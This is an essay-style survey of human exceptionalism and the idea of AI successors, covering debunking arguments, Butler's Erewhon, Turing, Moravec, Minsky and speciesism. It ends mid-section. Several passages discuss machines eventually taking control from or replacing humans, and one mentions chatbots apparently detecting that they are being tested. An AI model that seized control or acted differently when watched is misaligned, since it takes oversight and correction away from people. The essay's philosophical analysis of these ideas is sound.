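# Human exceptionalism and the idea of technological successors

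## What it means to say that humans are important

Human exceptionalism is the belief that humans differ from everything else in a way that gives them a higher standing. A technological successor is an artificial being, or a population of such beings, that takes over humanity's leading role or replaces humanity. Many people assume that humans will always be important, so they give little thought to successors. Critics regard this assumption as a habit of mind that has no evidence behind it and makes it harder to think clearly about machines that might one day replace humanity. Defenders reply that humans do have a special value, or at least that humans are entitled to care most about one another.

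Much of the quarrel turns on the word "important", which covers at least five claims:

1. Humans cause much of what happens.
2. Humans are the most capable beings.
3. Humans have a higher moral status than other beings.
4. Humans matter to humans.
5. Humans matter to the universe.

It is easy to accept one of these and deny another. Suppose a mother becomes convinced that machines will soon outdo people at every task and make most of the decisions that shape the world. She can still think it just as wrong as before for anyone to harm her son, and she will go on loving him. She may also doubt, without contradicting herself, that his existence makes any difference to the universe.

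### Five claims in one word

The causal importance of humans is how much of what happens depends on what they do. Importance is always relative to some domain, as the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane points out in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*. A slip of the tongue that offends a client may be important for a career but trivial for a country. Importance is also comparative, so the playwright Ben Jonson would have been a far more important figure if Shakespeare had died very young, even if Jonson's influence had stayed the same. Kahane is discussing importance as a difference to value, but the point also applies to causal importance. Humans could lose much of their causal importance without doing any less than they do now, because machines did more.

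Capability differs from influence. The microbes that first filled the air with oxygen changed the planet enormously without any real skill, while a brilliant prisoner may change nothing. Capability also varies by task, so someone may well think that machines have overtaken humans at arithmetic but not at raising children.

Moral status concerns how others ought to treat humans, rather than what humans can do. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*. A dog has it, for instance, if there is some reason to spare the dog pain for its own sake, whatever the effect on its owner. Some philosophers hold that moral status comes in degrees, with "full moral status" at the top. Full moral status brings a very strong presumption against killing a being or experimenting on it, even for the benefit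 of others. The reasons that moral status gives are impartial, so an intelligent Martian would have them as much as any human. A stronger reason to help one being does not always show that it has a higher moral status. There may be far more reason to save a person than a rabbit only because the person has more to lose by dying.

The claim that humans matter to humans is about ties like the one between parent and child. Besides the reasons everyone has not to kill a child, a parent has a further reason that comes from being its parent. The claim does not require humans to be superior, and a Martian could accept it as a fact about humans without caring about them. The British philosopher Bernard Williams contrasted this importance to us with "absolute importance", which would not depend on anyone's point of view.

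Cosmic significance is importance with the whole universe as the domain. Kahane uses a thought experiment to challenge the common assumption that it requires vast causal power. He imagines an "orbit turner", a device that lets humans shift the orbits of lifeless planets in distant galaxies. Moving these planets makes nothing better or worse. The device would give humanity immense causal reach, yet few people would want to use it in the hope of mattering. The philosopher Nick Hughes puts more weight on causal power than Kahane does, but he also distinguishes it from value. In the Irish Times' *Does the scale of the universe make human life pointless?* he grants that every individual is causally insignificant in the grand scheme of things, but adds that humanity may still be significant there in terms of value.

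Forecasters can try to predict whether humans will remain the main cause of events or the most capable beings around, but no forecast can answer the ethical question of whether humans deserve a higher standing. Humans might keep their full moral status even if machines outperformed them at everything. And if humans remained more capable than machines, that would not show that they have a higher status than other beings that can suffer.

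### Exceptionalism and anthropocentrism

Some definitions of human exceptionalism are harder to defend than others. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University and a leading critic of the belief, defined it in an interview with Jacobsen (*Jeff Sebo on Ethics, Sentience, and the Future of Moral Consideration*) as the view that humans always matter most and should always take priority. A reply to Sebo in Humanize's *Microbes Over People* (2025) calls this kind of definition "paltry" and says the belief is centrally about the intrinsic and equal dignity of every human being. The complaint has some force, because a single case in which an animal's interests should come first would refute the view Sebo describes without showing that humans lack equal dignity.

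A third version, the most common one according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*, bases moral status on capacities that only humans have. Proposed capacities include language and abstract thought. A machine with the relevant capacity would have the same claim to higher moral status, so humans would no longer be exceptional once someone built one. An exceptionalist can avoid this conclusion by basing moral status on simply being human, which would exclude all machines. But the exceptionalist must then answer the charge of speciesism, which is giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species.

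Anthropocentrism is a broader term that means putting humans at the centre of what one perceives, describes or values. The political philosopher Ben Mylius (2018) distinguishes these three forms in *Three Types of Anthropocentrism* and argues that environmental philosophers have often confused them.

*Perceptual* anthropocentrism is unavoidable because everything humans know has come to them through human senses. These senses miss most of what there is to detect. The eye generally responds only to wavelengths between about 380 and 800 nanometres, and the ear to frequencies between about 20 hertz and 20 kilohertz. Instruments help, but a human still has to read them. Mylius supposes that dingoes are dingo-centric in the same way.

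*Descriptive* anthropocentrism takes humans as the starting point of a description. An astronomer can put the sun at the centre of the solar system without implying that it is superior, and a textbook of human anatomy can leave out crabs without implying that they matter less. But people can make mistakes when they forget the starting point. Mylius describes one such mistake in four steps. Researchers study a phenomenon in humans, such as language. They give it a name that leaves out the word "human". They forget to ask how much of the concept is peculiar to humans, and then they "discover" that only humans have it. Anyone who asks whether a machine really understands or really creates may be making this mistake, but showing that they are requires an argument about the particular concept.

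*Normative* anthropocentrism gives humans a privileged place. Mylius calls it passive when a human-centred framework steers inquiry towards some questions and away from others, often without anyone noticing. It is active when it asserts that humans are superior or lays down rules on that basis. Human exceptionalism, as defined here, is active. Mylius explains how people slide into it from description. "Only humans have rationality" describes where rationality occurs, but it becomes a claim of superiority when the speaker silently adds "and this makes them better than everything else". Squid are also distinctive because they shoot ink when threatened, but nobody concludes from this that they stand apart from nature.

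Mylius also claims that nobody can build an ethics free of human bias on a human-centred description of the world. That seems too strong, since a person could start from human pain, find the same thing in pigs, and give the pigs' pain equal weight. The political theorist Tim Hayward, in *Anthropocentrism: A Misunderstood Problem* (1997), had already warned against treating a criticism of one kind of anthropocentrism as support for a criticism of another. Anyone who thinks it wrong to put humans first in ethics needs a separate argument for that view.

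Technological successors raise all three difficulties together, because people have to use human senses to imagine them, concepts made for humans to describe them, and human values to judge them. The philosopher David Roden wrote *Posthuman Life* (2015) about the successors that human technology might produce. *Note on Anthropocentrism* (2020) reports that he distrusts attempts to decide in advance how strange successors could be, because the limits people set depend on human-centred notions of "value" and "agency". Calling machines successors does not imply approval. The term covers both machines that lead while humans live on beside them and machines that outlast humans, and either outcome could be a catastrophe.

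### The critique in four steps

Stated as an argument, the critique of human importance runs as follows:

1. People believe that humans will stay important.
2. This belief comes from processes that would produce it whether or not it was true.
3. So the fact that people hold the belief is no evidence for it.
4. So the belief should not settle what anyone thinks about technological successors.

Critics point mostly to psychological processes. These include autobiographical memory, which is memory of one's own life with the self as the central figure, and self-belief, which is a person's confidence in their own worth, ability and influence. Whether these would produce a belief about the whole species is a hard empirical question, since people can think poorly of themselves and very highly of humanity.

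Critics of human importance can also equivocate between causal importance and moral status. A tendency to overrate one's own influence might explain why people expect humans to remain in control of events, but it would not obviously explain why they think torture is wrong. Debunking the belief that humans are causally important therefore does not show that they have less moral status.

### What a debunking argument can show

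The critique is a debunking argument, which aims to show that a belief is unsupported because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) finds two premises in every argument of this type. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds the belief. The epistemic premise is that this process does not track the truth. If both hold, the belief is unjustified. Kahane's simplest example is a person who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. A more realistic one is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much.

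The cause of a belief often has no bearing on whether the belief is sound, and dismissing an idea merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Someone once suggested that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Kahane observes that even if they did, a critic would still have to find fault with Marx's reasons. The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes the same point with the smoking ban in Nazi Germany. The ban's origin does not discredit it, because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful.

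So the causal premise has to claim that an off-track process produced the belief without help from anything that does track the truth. A weaker premise, that something irrelevant to the truth played a part in forming the belief, would apply to every belief. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Someone may first believe out of vanity that humans will stay in charge, and later find good reasons to believe it. If those reasons now sustain the belief, the vanity no longer counts against it, unless the person also accepted those reasons out of vanity.

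A successful debunking argument removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. If someone believes that it is raining in Lima because of a coin toss, the belief is baseless, but it may still be raining there. Similarly, a critic who showed that people have no good grounds for expecting humans to stay important would not have shown that machines will replace them.

How much the debunking argument weakens a belief in human importance depends on the kind of importance. Forecasts of causal importance and capability can be checked against outside evidence, such as what machines can do and who controls them, so the origin of the forecast soon matters little. Beliefs about moral status are more vulnerable. Kahane notes that in ethics, reasons eventually run out and people fall back on intuition. If an intuition was the only support for a belief, debunking it may leave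 no reason to hold the belief. The argument does not affect the claim that humans matter to humans, because whatever process makes people care about one another also makes the claim true.

Kahane warns that evolutionary debunking is hard to confine to a chosen target, because natural selection has shaped so many human values. A critic who dismisses the belief that humans have a higher status as a by-product of selection needs a reason not to dismiss the belief that suffering is bad, which also has an evolutionary history. Arguments that a machine could have moral status often start from that second belief.

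*The Memetics of AI Successionism* applies the same argument to successionism, the view that AI taking humanity's place would be acceptable or good. It starts with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding ideas that conflict. Where that discomfort is widespread, a story that relieves it can spread whether or not it is true. This explains why successionism might appeal to people but doesn't refute it, just as critics don't refute the belief that humans are important by explaining why people hold it.

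### Three ways the belief may obstruct thought

Critics blame the belief in human importance for three distinct failures.

Some people dismiss the prospect of technological successors. In *The AI Delusion*, Andy Miah describes a growing tendency to respond to each advance in AI by insisting that creativity is irreducible, or that something essential will always be beyond machines. He considers this a long-standing reflex. If they are wrong, their mistake is about capability and causal importance, and events can reveal it. This criticism doesn't apply to someone who has examined a particular system and found it inadequate.

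People may also accept that successors are possible but underrate their worth. According to *Anthropocentrism*, consciousness researchers cannot escape the human standpoint, and the biases that held back the study of animal minds may now distort judgements about machines. Sebo uses the word "substratism" for discrimination based on what a mind is made of. In his conversation with Jacobsen, he illustrates it by imagining that a genetic test reveals one of your roommates to be a Neanderthal and the other an android. The Neanderthal plainly still matters. It is uncertain whether the android feels anything, but Sebo thinks this doubt does not justify giving its interests no weight. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) considers the possibility that the interests of near-future AI systems could outweigh those of humans. Human-centred judgement can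 also overrate machines. Sebo expects people to credit chatbots with minds because they talk like humans, and to overlook less human-like systems that are more likely to be conscious.

The last complaint is that people fail to prepare. In Norton Learning Blog's *Who Matters* (2026), Sebo grants that current AI systems may have only a low probability of being sentient, that is, of having good or bad experiences. He expects the probability to rise, and wants people to start preparing now so that they do not repeat with machines the mistakes they made with animals. Sebo is concerned with what humans may owe to AI systems, which is a separate matter from preparing for humans to lose their leading role. Failure to prepare for that loss is less closely linked to exceptionalism than critics tend to assume. The complacent forecast that humans will always be in charge discourages planning, but the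 judgement that humans have a special value does not. Somebody who thinks nothing matters more than humanity has the strongest motive to take the prospect of its replacement seriously.

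## From Copernicus to Minsky: human centrality and the first machine successors, 1543 to 1994

### A world made for humans

Europeans long believed that the world existed for humans. In the book of Genesis, God makes humans in his own image and gives them dominion over the other animals. The Stoics, a school of Greek and Roman philosophers, independently reached a similar view. One of them, Chrysippus, held that nature gave the pig a soul to serve as salt and keep its meat from spoiling. Renaissance writers added praise of human freedom. In Giovanni Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486), God fixes the nature of every other creature but leaves Adam to choose his own, so that he can sink to the level of the beasts or rise to that of the angels.

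In *Man and the Natural World* (1983), the historian Keith Thomas shows how far people in early modern England took the idea of human centrality. They said that lice existed to encourage cleanliness, weeds to keep farmers busy, and songbirds to entertain people. When travellers reported that Buddhists and Hindus treated animals with respect, most people in England reacted with bafflement and scorn.

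The French essayist Michel de Montaigne was an early dissenter from human exceptionalism. In his *Apology for Raymond Sebond* (1580), he wondered whether his cat was playing with him when he thought he was playing with her. He also imagined a gosling reasoning that the universe exists for geese, because the earth is there for it to walk on, the sun gives it light, and humans house and feed it. The gosling knows that humans also eat geese, but notes that worms eat humans. Any creature could reason this way from its own needs and conclude that everything exists for its benefit. These conclusions cannot all be true, so the reasoning is no evidence that the universe exists for humans.

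### The displacement argument

In 1543 the astronomer Nicolaus Copernicus published his case that the Earth goes round the Sun, and in 1859 Charles Darwin published his theory of evolution by natural selection. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, counted both among the three wounds that science had dealt to humanity's self-love, in a 1917 essay published in English as *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis* (1920).

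Copernicus struck the cosmological blow. People could not feel the Earth move, and wherever they looked they saw themselves at the centre of a circle. They took this central position as a sign that the Earth dominated the universe, which suited their inclination to feel like its lords. Darwin struck the biological blow. Humans already had power over the other animals, but they had also denied them reason and claimed an immortal soul and a divine origin for themselves. Freud credited the psychological blow to psychoanalysis. People assume that they know and can control what goes on in their own minds, but Freud held that much of it is unconscious, so that "the Ego is not master in its own house".

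Freud wanted to explain why people disliked psychoanalysis, and his explanation is convenient for him because it makes any rejection of his theory look like hurt pride. Someone might also reject it because the clinical evidence seemed poor. Freud also says in the essay that children see no gulf between themselves and animals, and that peoples who traced their descent to an animal ancestor saw none either. He calls the conceit a later development, which fits badly with the idea of a universal self-love. If he is right, people learn at least this part of human exceptionalism from the adults around them, and vanity alone cannot explain it.

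Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, co-authored a paper that extends the series to AI. In it, Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026) call AI the fourth "decentering revolution", which removes humans from the summit of intelligence. They expect people to feel this one sooner, because absorbing Copernicus or Darwin took study, while anyone can come across AI when writing a message. They do not claim that AI is superior in general, only that it performs strongly on particular tasks.

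*The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton put it more bluntly at a conference in New York. This time he left Freud out and predicted that the creation of a new type of being would be the third great humiliation. He said that people were reacting as they once had to Copernicus and Darwin, by insisting that there is something really special about people. Hinton agreed that people are special to other people, but he expected AI systems to eventually acquire everything else about them. Neither remark settles what moral status humans have.

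Hinton also said in the interview for Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* that today's systems are already conscious. He argued that chatbots sometimes ask whether someone is testing them, that researchers then write that the chatbot was "aware" of the test, and that in everyday speech this means conscious. This is weak evidence, since a researcher may mean only that the system detected the test. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang compares belief in a conscious chatbot to falling for a convincing deepfake. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose rebuttal Lichtenberg reports, calls chatbots "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of actual beings. If Marcus is right, machines are not yet conscious, although they could still outdo humans at one task after another.

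### What a change of place or ancestry shows

The displacement argument is an induction: people once believed that they stood at the centre of the universe, had an origin separate from the animals and ruled their own minds, and all of these beliefs were false, so the next flattering belief will probably be false too.

The sample is biased because it includes only flattering beliefs about humanity that failed. People have also underrated humanity. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that humans would never learn what the stars are made of, but within a few decades astronomers were working it out from starlight. A list of such mistakes would support the opposite conclusion. Freud's contribution is also much less secure than those of Copernicus and Darwin, whose findings have far better evidence behind them than psychoanalysis does.

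It is also unclear how the Earth's position could affect the value of humans. If astronomers discovered that the Earth was at the exact centre of the universe, nobody would conclude that human pain mattered more. Even before Copernicus, the centre was not clearly a place of honour. Dante put Satan there, at the bottom of hell, and in 1610 Galileo promised to show that the Earth was not the universe's rubbish heap. Some people may have inferred from the Earth's position that humans were important, as Freud says, but Copernicus only took away a bad reason for thinking so.

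Ancestry matters a little more. A surgeon is no less skilled because her distant ancestors were fish. But someone who denied that dogs could suffer, on the ground that they had nothing in common with humans, would have to reconsider after reading Darwin. The discovery of shared ancestry gives people reason to think better of animals, but not to think worse of humans.

The discoveries most weakened the claim that the world was made for humans, because that is a claim about fact. Thomas describes how English geologists came to believe that the Earth had existed for some 70,000 years before anyone lived on it, which was hard to explain if it had been made for humans.

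The induction is weaker still because AI differs from the earlier cases. Copernicus found that the Earth had never been at the centre, and Darwin found that humans had never been a separate creation. But humans really were the best mathematicians on Earth for as long as mathematics had existed. If machines overtake them, humans will have lost a real lead, and their past illusions are a poor guide to whether that will happen. This history gives people some reason to distrust flattering beliefs, but only while they have little direct evidence of what machines can do.

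### Butler's mechanical kingdom

Samuel Butler, a young Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, applied Darwin's theory to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that The Press of Christchurch printed on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. He had obtained *On the Origin of Species* shortly after arriving in New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about mechanisation and evolution. In the letter, Butler asks what sort of creature will succeed humans as the ruler of the earth, and answers that humans are building it themselves.

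Butler begins by contrasting the rapid progress of machines, from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship, with the very slow progress of animals and plants. Usefulness to humans does for machines what natural selection does for living things, since people keep and improve the designs that serve them. Watches may therefore drive clocks to extinction. This process can produce a successor even if nobody wants one, because people keep making machines more powerful and better at regulating themselves. He expects self-regulation to be for machines what intellect has been for humans.

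Butler writes that in the course of ages humans will find themselves "the inferior race", with less power and self-control than the machines, which will feel no jealousy, greed or guilt. Humans will then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He says humans will probably be better off, because machines will need people to feed them, repair them and produce their young. In support, he claims that meat-eating has, on balance, made farm animals happier.

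Butler's humans remain important after they lose their leading role, because the machines could not survive without human labour, just as a Victorian farm could not run without horses. But this protects humans only while the machines depend on them, and Butler admits that this dependence might end. He observes that machinery already helps to make machinery, and that it may one day reproduce in ways nobody can yet imagine.

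The letter-writer in The Press then abruptly calls for war to the death against every machine of every sort. To anyone who objects that this is impossible, he replies that the impossibility only proves that human servitude has begun. That does not follow, because people can depend on something without being ruled by it, as they depend on oxygen.

Butler wrote in his preface to the revised *Erewhon* that this letter was the first part of the novel to be written. In *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a hidden country whose people gave up advanced machinery centuries earlier, after a professor persuaded them that machines would supplant humanity. The traveller translates the professor's treatise, the "Book of the Machines".

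The professor adds that machines' having little consciousness now does not show that they will never become conscious. An observer of the young Earth, then a hot and lifeless ball, would have seen no sign that it would one day hold conscious beings. He also develops the argument about speed. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years and notes that machines have made their great advances in the last thousand. He fears the rate at which machines are turning into something else, not any machine that exists now.

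He also answers those who think humans are safe because machines cannot breed without them. Red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet everyone agrees that clover reproduces, and humans may serve machines as the bee serves clover. Humans already depend on machines so heavily, he argues, that the species would be extinct in six weeks if people lost all their tools and clothing and all knowledge of how to make more.

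This last point rules out the remedy in the letter, so the professor asks only that people destroy the machines they can spare. The Erewhonians scrap everything that has been in use for less than 271 years, a figure they reach by haggling, and forbid all further inventions. A civil war over the matter kills half the population. Butler may be mocking the destruction of the machines as much as the complacency it was meant to correct. He certainly did not intend to mock Darwin, though some reviewers thought he did.

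The professor's deepest motive is pride. He says he would lose all self-respect if he thought even his remotest ancestors were not human, and he feels the same about his descendants. Readers in 1872 would have recognised a common reaction to Darwin. Since the professor's remotest ancestors were not human, the joke suggests that his horror at non-human descendants is equally silly. This works well against wounded pride, but it does not address a more ordinary fear. Having apes for ancestors does people no harm, but a successor could take their freedom or their lives.

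Another Erewhonian writer rejects the idea that humans and machines are competing races. He regards machines as extra limbs kept outside the body, so that a spade is a lengthened forearm. If machines are parts of people, an improvement in machines is an improvement in people, and there is no rival to fear. This is plausible for a spade, which does nothing until someone picks it up, but less so for the self-acting machines that worried the professor. Butler recalled that the view of machines as limbs came from a second article, which looked at machines from a different point of view and eventually led him to his own theory about living things.

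### Turing on the wish to be superior

The British mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, took the machines in *Erewhon* seriously enough to cite them. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator questions a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He then answered a list of objections, beginning with two about the special position of humans.

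According to the theological objection, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to humans but not to animals or machines. Turing accepted none of this, but he replied in theological terms. He thought the objection restricted God's omnipotence, since God could surely give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, presumably along with a better brain, and the same applies to a machine. The machine's builders would not be usurping God's power any more than parents do when they have children. In both cases humans would only be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine with a soul is impossible, but a believer can accept that God could give souls to machines and still doubt that he ever will.

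The other objection, which Turing called "heads in the sand", is that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. He remarked that people seldom put it so openly, but it affects most of those who consider the question. He thought we like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would like it best if they were *necessarily* superior, because then they could never lose their commanding position. He saw the same feeling behind the popularity of the theological objection, and expected it to be strong in intellectuals, who value thinking more than most. He offered no refutation, writing that consolation would be more appropriate and that they might look for it in the transmigration of souls.

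This is an early version of the claim that belief in human superiority obstructs thought about machines. Turing's only evidence for it was his own observation of people. He gave a second explanation of their disbelief, unrelated to vanity. People see thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly and useful for only one purpose, and conclude that machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. People who have generalised from too few machines should change their minds when they meet a better one, but people who are protecting their pride may look for a new reason to feel superior.

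The argument that Turing mocks is bad, because a thing can be dreadful and still happen. But its premise supports a better argument, that if thinking machines would be dreadful, people should not build them. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) separates these two issues in Turing's writings from 1947 to 1951. In a 1948 report, Turing listed among the objections to thinking machines an unwillingness to admit rivals in intellectual power and a religious belief that trying to build them was "Promethean irreverence". He dismissed both as purely emotional. That may be a fair reply to people who cannot bear the idea of a rival, but it does not answer people who worry about what the rival might do.

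In a 1951 BBC talk, one of two that Gonçalves quotes, Turing said that even if humans could keep intelligent machines subservient, perhaps by switching off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared this to the prospect of pigs or rats overtaking humans in intelligence, which nobody worries about because it seems millions of years away. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

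In the other talk, Turing expected machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" soon after they began to think. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He thought intellectuals who feared for their jobs were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. He concluded that at some stage we should have to expect the machines to take control, as in *Erewhon*. He had given reasons for expecting machines to become cleverer than humans, but he moved from there to control in a single sentence. A government may employ advisers who are much cleverer than its ministers without handing over power to them, and whether the same would hold for machines needs a separate argument.

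Readers disagree about how much of this Turing meant. The philosopher Jack Copeland called it "comic-strip stuff", while Diane Proudfoot, another Turing scholar, considered it gently mocking but partly serious. Gonçalves reads it as satire aimed at intellectuals who would give up independent thought to keep their power, and believes Turing hoped intelligent machines would spread power more widely. Turing made similar points every year from 1947 to 1951, so he was probably not only joking about the possibility. But he may not have looked forward to it, since he also called it a danger that can give us anxiety.

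### Moravec and Minsky

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked forward to machines succeeding humans. His book *Mind Children* (1988) describes a "postbiological" future in which machines inherit human culture and carry it on without human genes. He estimated the computing power needed to match the retina, scaled this up to the whole brain, and arrived at about ten trillion calculations per second. He expected personal computers to reach that speed by 2030.

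In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) loosely compared the development of robots to animal evolution. Industrial machinery without computers was about as flexible in its behaviour as a single-celled organism, and the best computer-controlled robots were like simple invertebrates. He expected a thousandfold increase in computer power during the 1990s to make reptile-like machines possible, and the next half century to bring robots that learned like mammals. He admitted that there was a long way to go, and noted in *The Age of Robots* that the best robots of the day cost as much as houses and had few profitable uses outside jobs such as spray-painting and spot-welding cars. His forecast of the order in which abilities will appear depends on programmers finding ways to turn more computing power into more ability.

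According to Platt's *Superhumanism*, Moravec thought that robots would be as smart as humans by 2040 and would then displace them as the dominant form of life. This didn't worry him, because he believed the robots would love us. He also thought the human body was poor equipment for science. He told Platt that people need years of unnatural training to get their brains even half suited to the work, and that their brains start to deteriorate soon afterwards.

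In *Mind Children* the machines work for humans at first, then leave like grown children to seek their own fortunes while their aged parents fade away. Moravec thinks very little need be lost, because the machines could store almost everything about humanity, perhaps down to the workings of individual minds. But if they only stored this information, a great deal would be lost. A perfect record of a dead woman's life may be precious to historians, but it does not let her live any longer. Moravec would do better to say that the machines could run the recorded minds, so that people went on living in a new form. He would then need to show that the copy is the same person, and if it is, the people copied would not have faded away.

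Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI at MIT, had long thought that machines would overtake humans. *The Mind of the Machine* repeats his earlier statement that it is unreasonable to think machines could become nearly as intelligent as humans and then stop. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) approached the subject of successors through human ageing. Medicine has greatly raised the average lifespan but not the maximum, which he puts at about 115 years. He argues that cells make too many types of random error for any simple mechanism to correct them all, so people will have to replace their worn-out parts and eventually their brains.

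Minsky also thinks brains learn too slowly. He cites experiments that Thomas Landauer reviewed, in which people never learned more than about two bits of information per second for any extended period. At that rate, someone who learned for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would acquire about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. An artificial brain might think a million times faster than a human one, so half a minute would seem to it as long as a year. Minsky rejects philosophers' claims that machines will always lack some vital ingredient such as consciousness or spirit, because he thinks all their proofs assume what they set out to prove.

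Minsky thinks that people will turn themselves into machines as they replace more and more of their parts, so he sees little sense in asking whether machines will replace "us". He prefers Moravec's idea that future machines are our "mind-children". But replacing our own parts and building new minds lead to different futures. In the first, a woman replaces her failing brain piece by piece and lives on for centuries, and if she survives each operation, nobody has taken her place. In the second, engineers build a new mind in a laboratory, and she dies at ninety as she would have anyway. Gradual replacement may show that the line between humans and machines can blur, but it doesn't make the laboratory's machine a continuation of her.

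Minsky ends his article by saying that robots will inherit the earth, "but they will be our children". He argues that humans owe their minds to all the creatures that ever took part in the struggle of evolution, and must ensure that this work does not end in meaningless waste. That is a value judgement, and his forecasts do not support it. Someone could believe everything he says about nanotechnology and still think that the work of evolution would be wasted if it ended in machines, or that it never had a purpose.

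### Would the machines be our children?

The comparison with children has lasted. The philosopher John Danaher has since written about artificial offspring, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton uses the comparison to defend succession. The comparison can make the end of human leadership seem natural and even happy, since parents generally hope their children will outlive them and do better than they did. The comfort it offers depends on which features of parenthood carry over to machines.

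Intelligent machines would be descendants of humans in at least a thin causal sense. They would exist because humans made them, and would bear many marks of their makers. But humans also make bridges and nuclear waste, and no one feels like a parent to those. Having made something is not in itself a reason to be glad when it takes over. Calling the machines "our" children is also misleading when a few companies build them. Most people have no say in what those companies make, and may not want such offspring.

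Upbringing carries over better to machines. A system trained on human writing learns a good deal from it, and the people who choose the writing have some of the responsibilities of a parent. According to Lichtenberg, when Hinton was asked about training data, he replied that you would probably not teach your child to read on the diaries of serial killers. He thinks developers have to model and cultivate goodness from the start. But a human baby is born with a capacity for sympathy and a tendency to become attached to the people who look after it, while a machine starts with whatever its builders put in. Hinton complains that companies are racing to make AI more intelligent and putting little effort into making it care about people.

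Inherited values are therefore the most important feature, but nobody can take them for granted. Parents and children quarrel about politics and religion, but they share a human nature, and even a rebellious daughter will usually want friendship and dislike pain. Moravec simply expects robots to love their makers. Minsky is more careful and asks what mind-children should know, how many there should be, and who should decide their attributes, but he leaves these questions open. Without the answers, people can infer very little from the word "children" about how the machines would treat them.

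Succession within a family also differs from the succession that Moravec describes. Parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, but humanity has no such natural lifespan, and the machines it built could be part of the reason it faded away. When parents die, their human descendants remain, so parents can hope that their children will outlive them without hoping for humanity to end.

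Anyone who takes seriously the comparison between machines with minds and children must also accept that the machines' makers would have the duties of parents, and could not sell them or design them to be obedient servants. Much of what companies now want from AI would then be wrong. But makers have no reason to step aside for machines that are only products.

Hinton has also reversed the comparison, making AI the parent. *Hinton and AI* (Contemporary Quotations, 2025) records him saying in August 2025 that AI systems must still care about humans once they are smarter and more powerful, and that "we'll be its babies". If AI is not going to parent him, he said, it is going to replace him. The two versions are compatible, since children whose parents raised them well sometimes look after them in old age. But mothers evolved over millions of years to care for babies who could not force them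 to, whereas engineers would have to produce that care deliberately, before the machines surpassed them.

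## Is preferring humans a prejudice? 1970 to the present

Turing suspected that people want to believe humans are superior, but someone can put humans first without believing that. Since 1970 philosophers have argued over whether putting humans first is a prejudice. They have mostly discussed animals, but a rule against favouring humans over pigs may also apply to favouring humans over artificial minds.

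### The charge of speciesism

Richard Ryder, a clinical psychologist in Oxford, thought of the word "speciesism" in the bath one day in 1970. *Science and Speciesism* (Hopster, 2022) describes how he used it in a 400-word leaflet that he circulated around the city. In an essay the following year, Ryder argued that "race" and "species" are both vague terms that sort living things largely by appearance, and that discriminating by species is as illogical as discriminating by race. The vagueness does not help his case, because "child" is a vague term too and keeping children out of the army is not prejudice. His better argument is that if it is wrong to make innocent humans suffer on purpose, it must also be wrong to do this to innocent animals.

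Ryder (2023), in *Speciesism and Painism*, holds that the only moral wrong is causing or permitting pain to others, where "pain" covers every kind of suffering from boredom to grief. A given amount of pain matters equally in a human, a dog, a robot or an alien. A robot that felt nothing would therefore have no moral claim on anyone, so people can reject speciesism without having to respect machines for their intelligence.

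Peter Singer, an Australian philosophy student at Oxford, got in touch with Ryder and later made the word "speciesism" famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). His argument starts from equality among humans. People differ in intelligence and strength, but few think that clever people may ignore the interests of less clever ones. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* quotes Singer's conclusion that equality is "a moral ideal, not a simple assertion of fact". This ideal requires people to give the same weight to similar interests, whoever has them. By this reasoning, low intelligence is no more a reason to discount a pig's pain than a human's.

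This principle of equal consideration does not require equal treatment, since a dog has no use for a vote. Nor does it make all lives equally valuable. Singer thinks that pain of a given intensity is equally bad in any creature, but that death is a greater loss to a being that is aware of its own existence over time. The philosopher Carl Cohen objected that species differ in morally relevant ways and races do not. Hopster points out that this does not refute Singer, who asks for equal weight only where the interests are alike.

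The comparison with racism is not enough to show that favouring humans is a prejudice, though. Racists and people who favour humans both give extra weight to members of their own group. But so do parents who favour their own children, and hardly anyone calls that a prejudice. The critic still has to show that species is more like race than like family.

### Humans who lack the special capacities

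The most common defence of human priority appeals to capacities that only humans have. In 1789 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham observed that a full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. Philosophers have since developed his observation into an argument that no capacity puts all humans above all animals. Some humans, such as infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities, lack the capacities that only humans have, and many animals share the capacities that all humans have.

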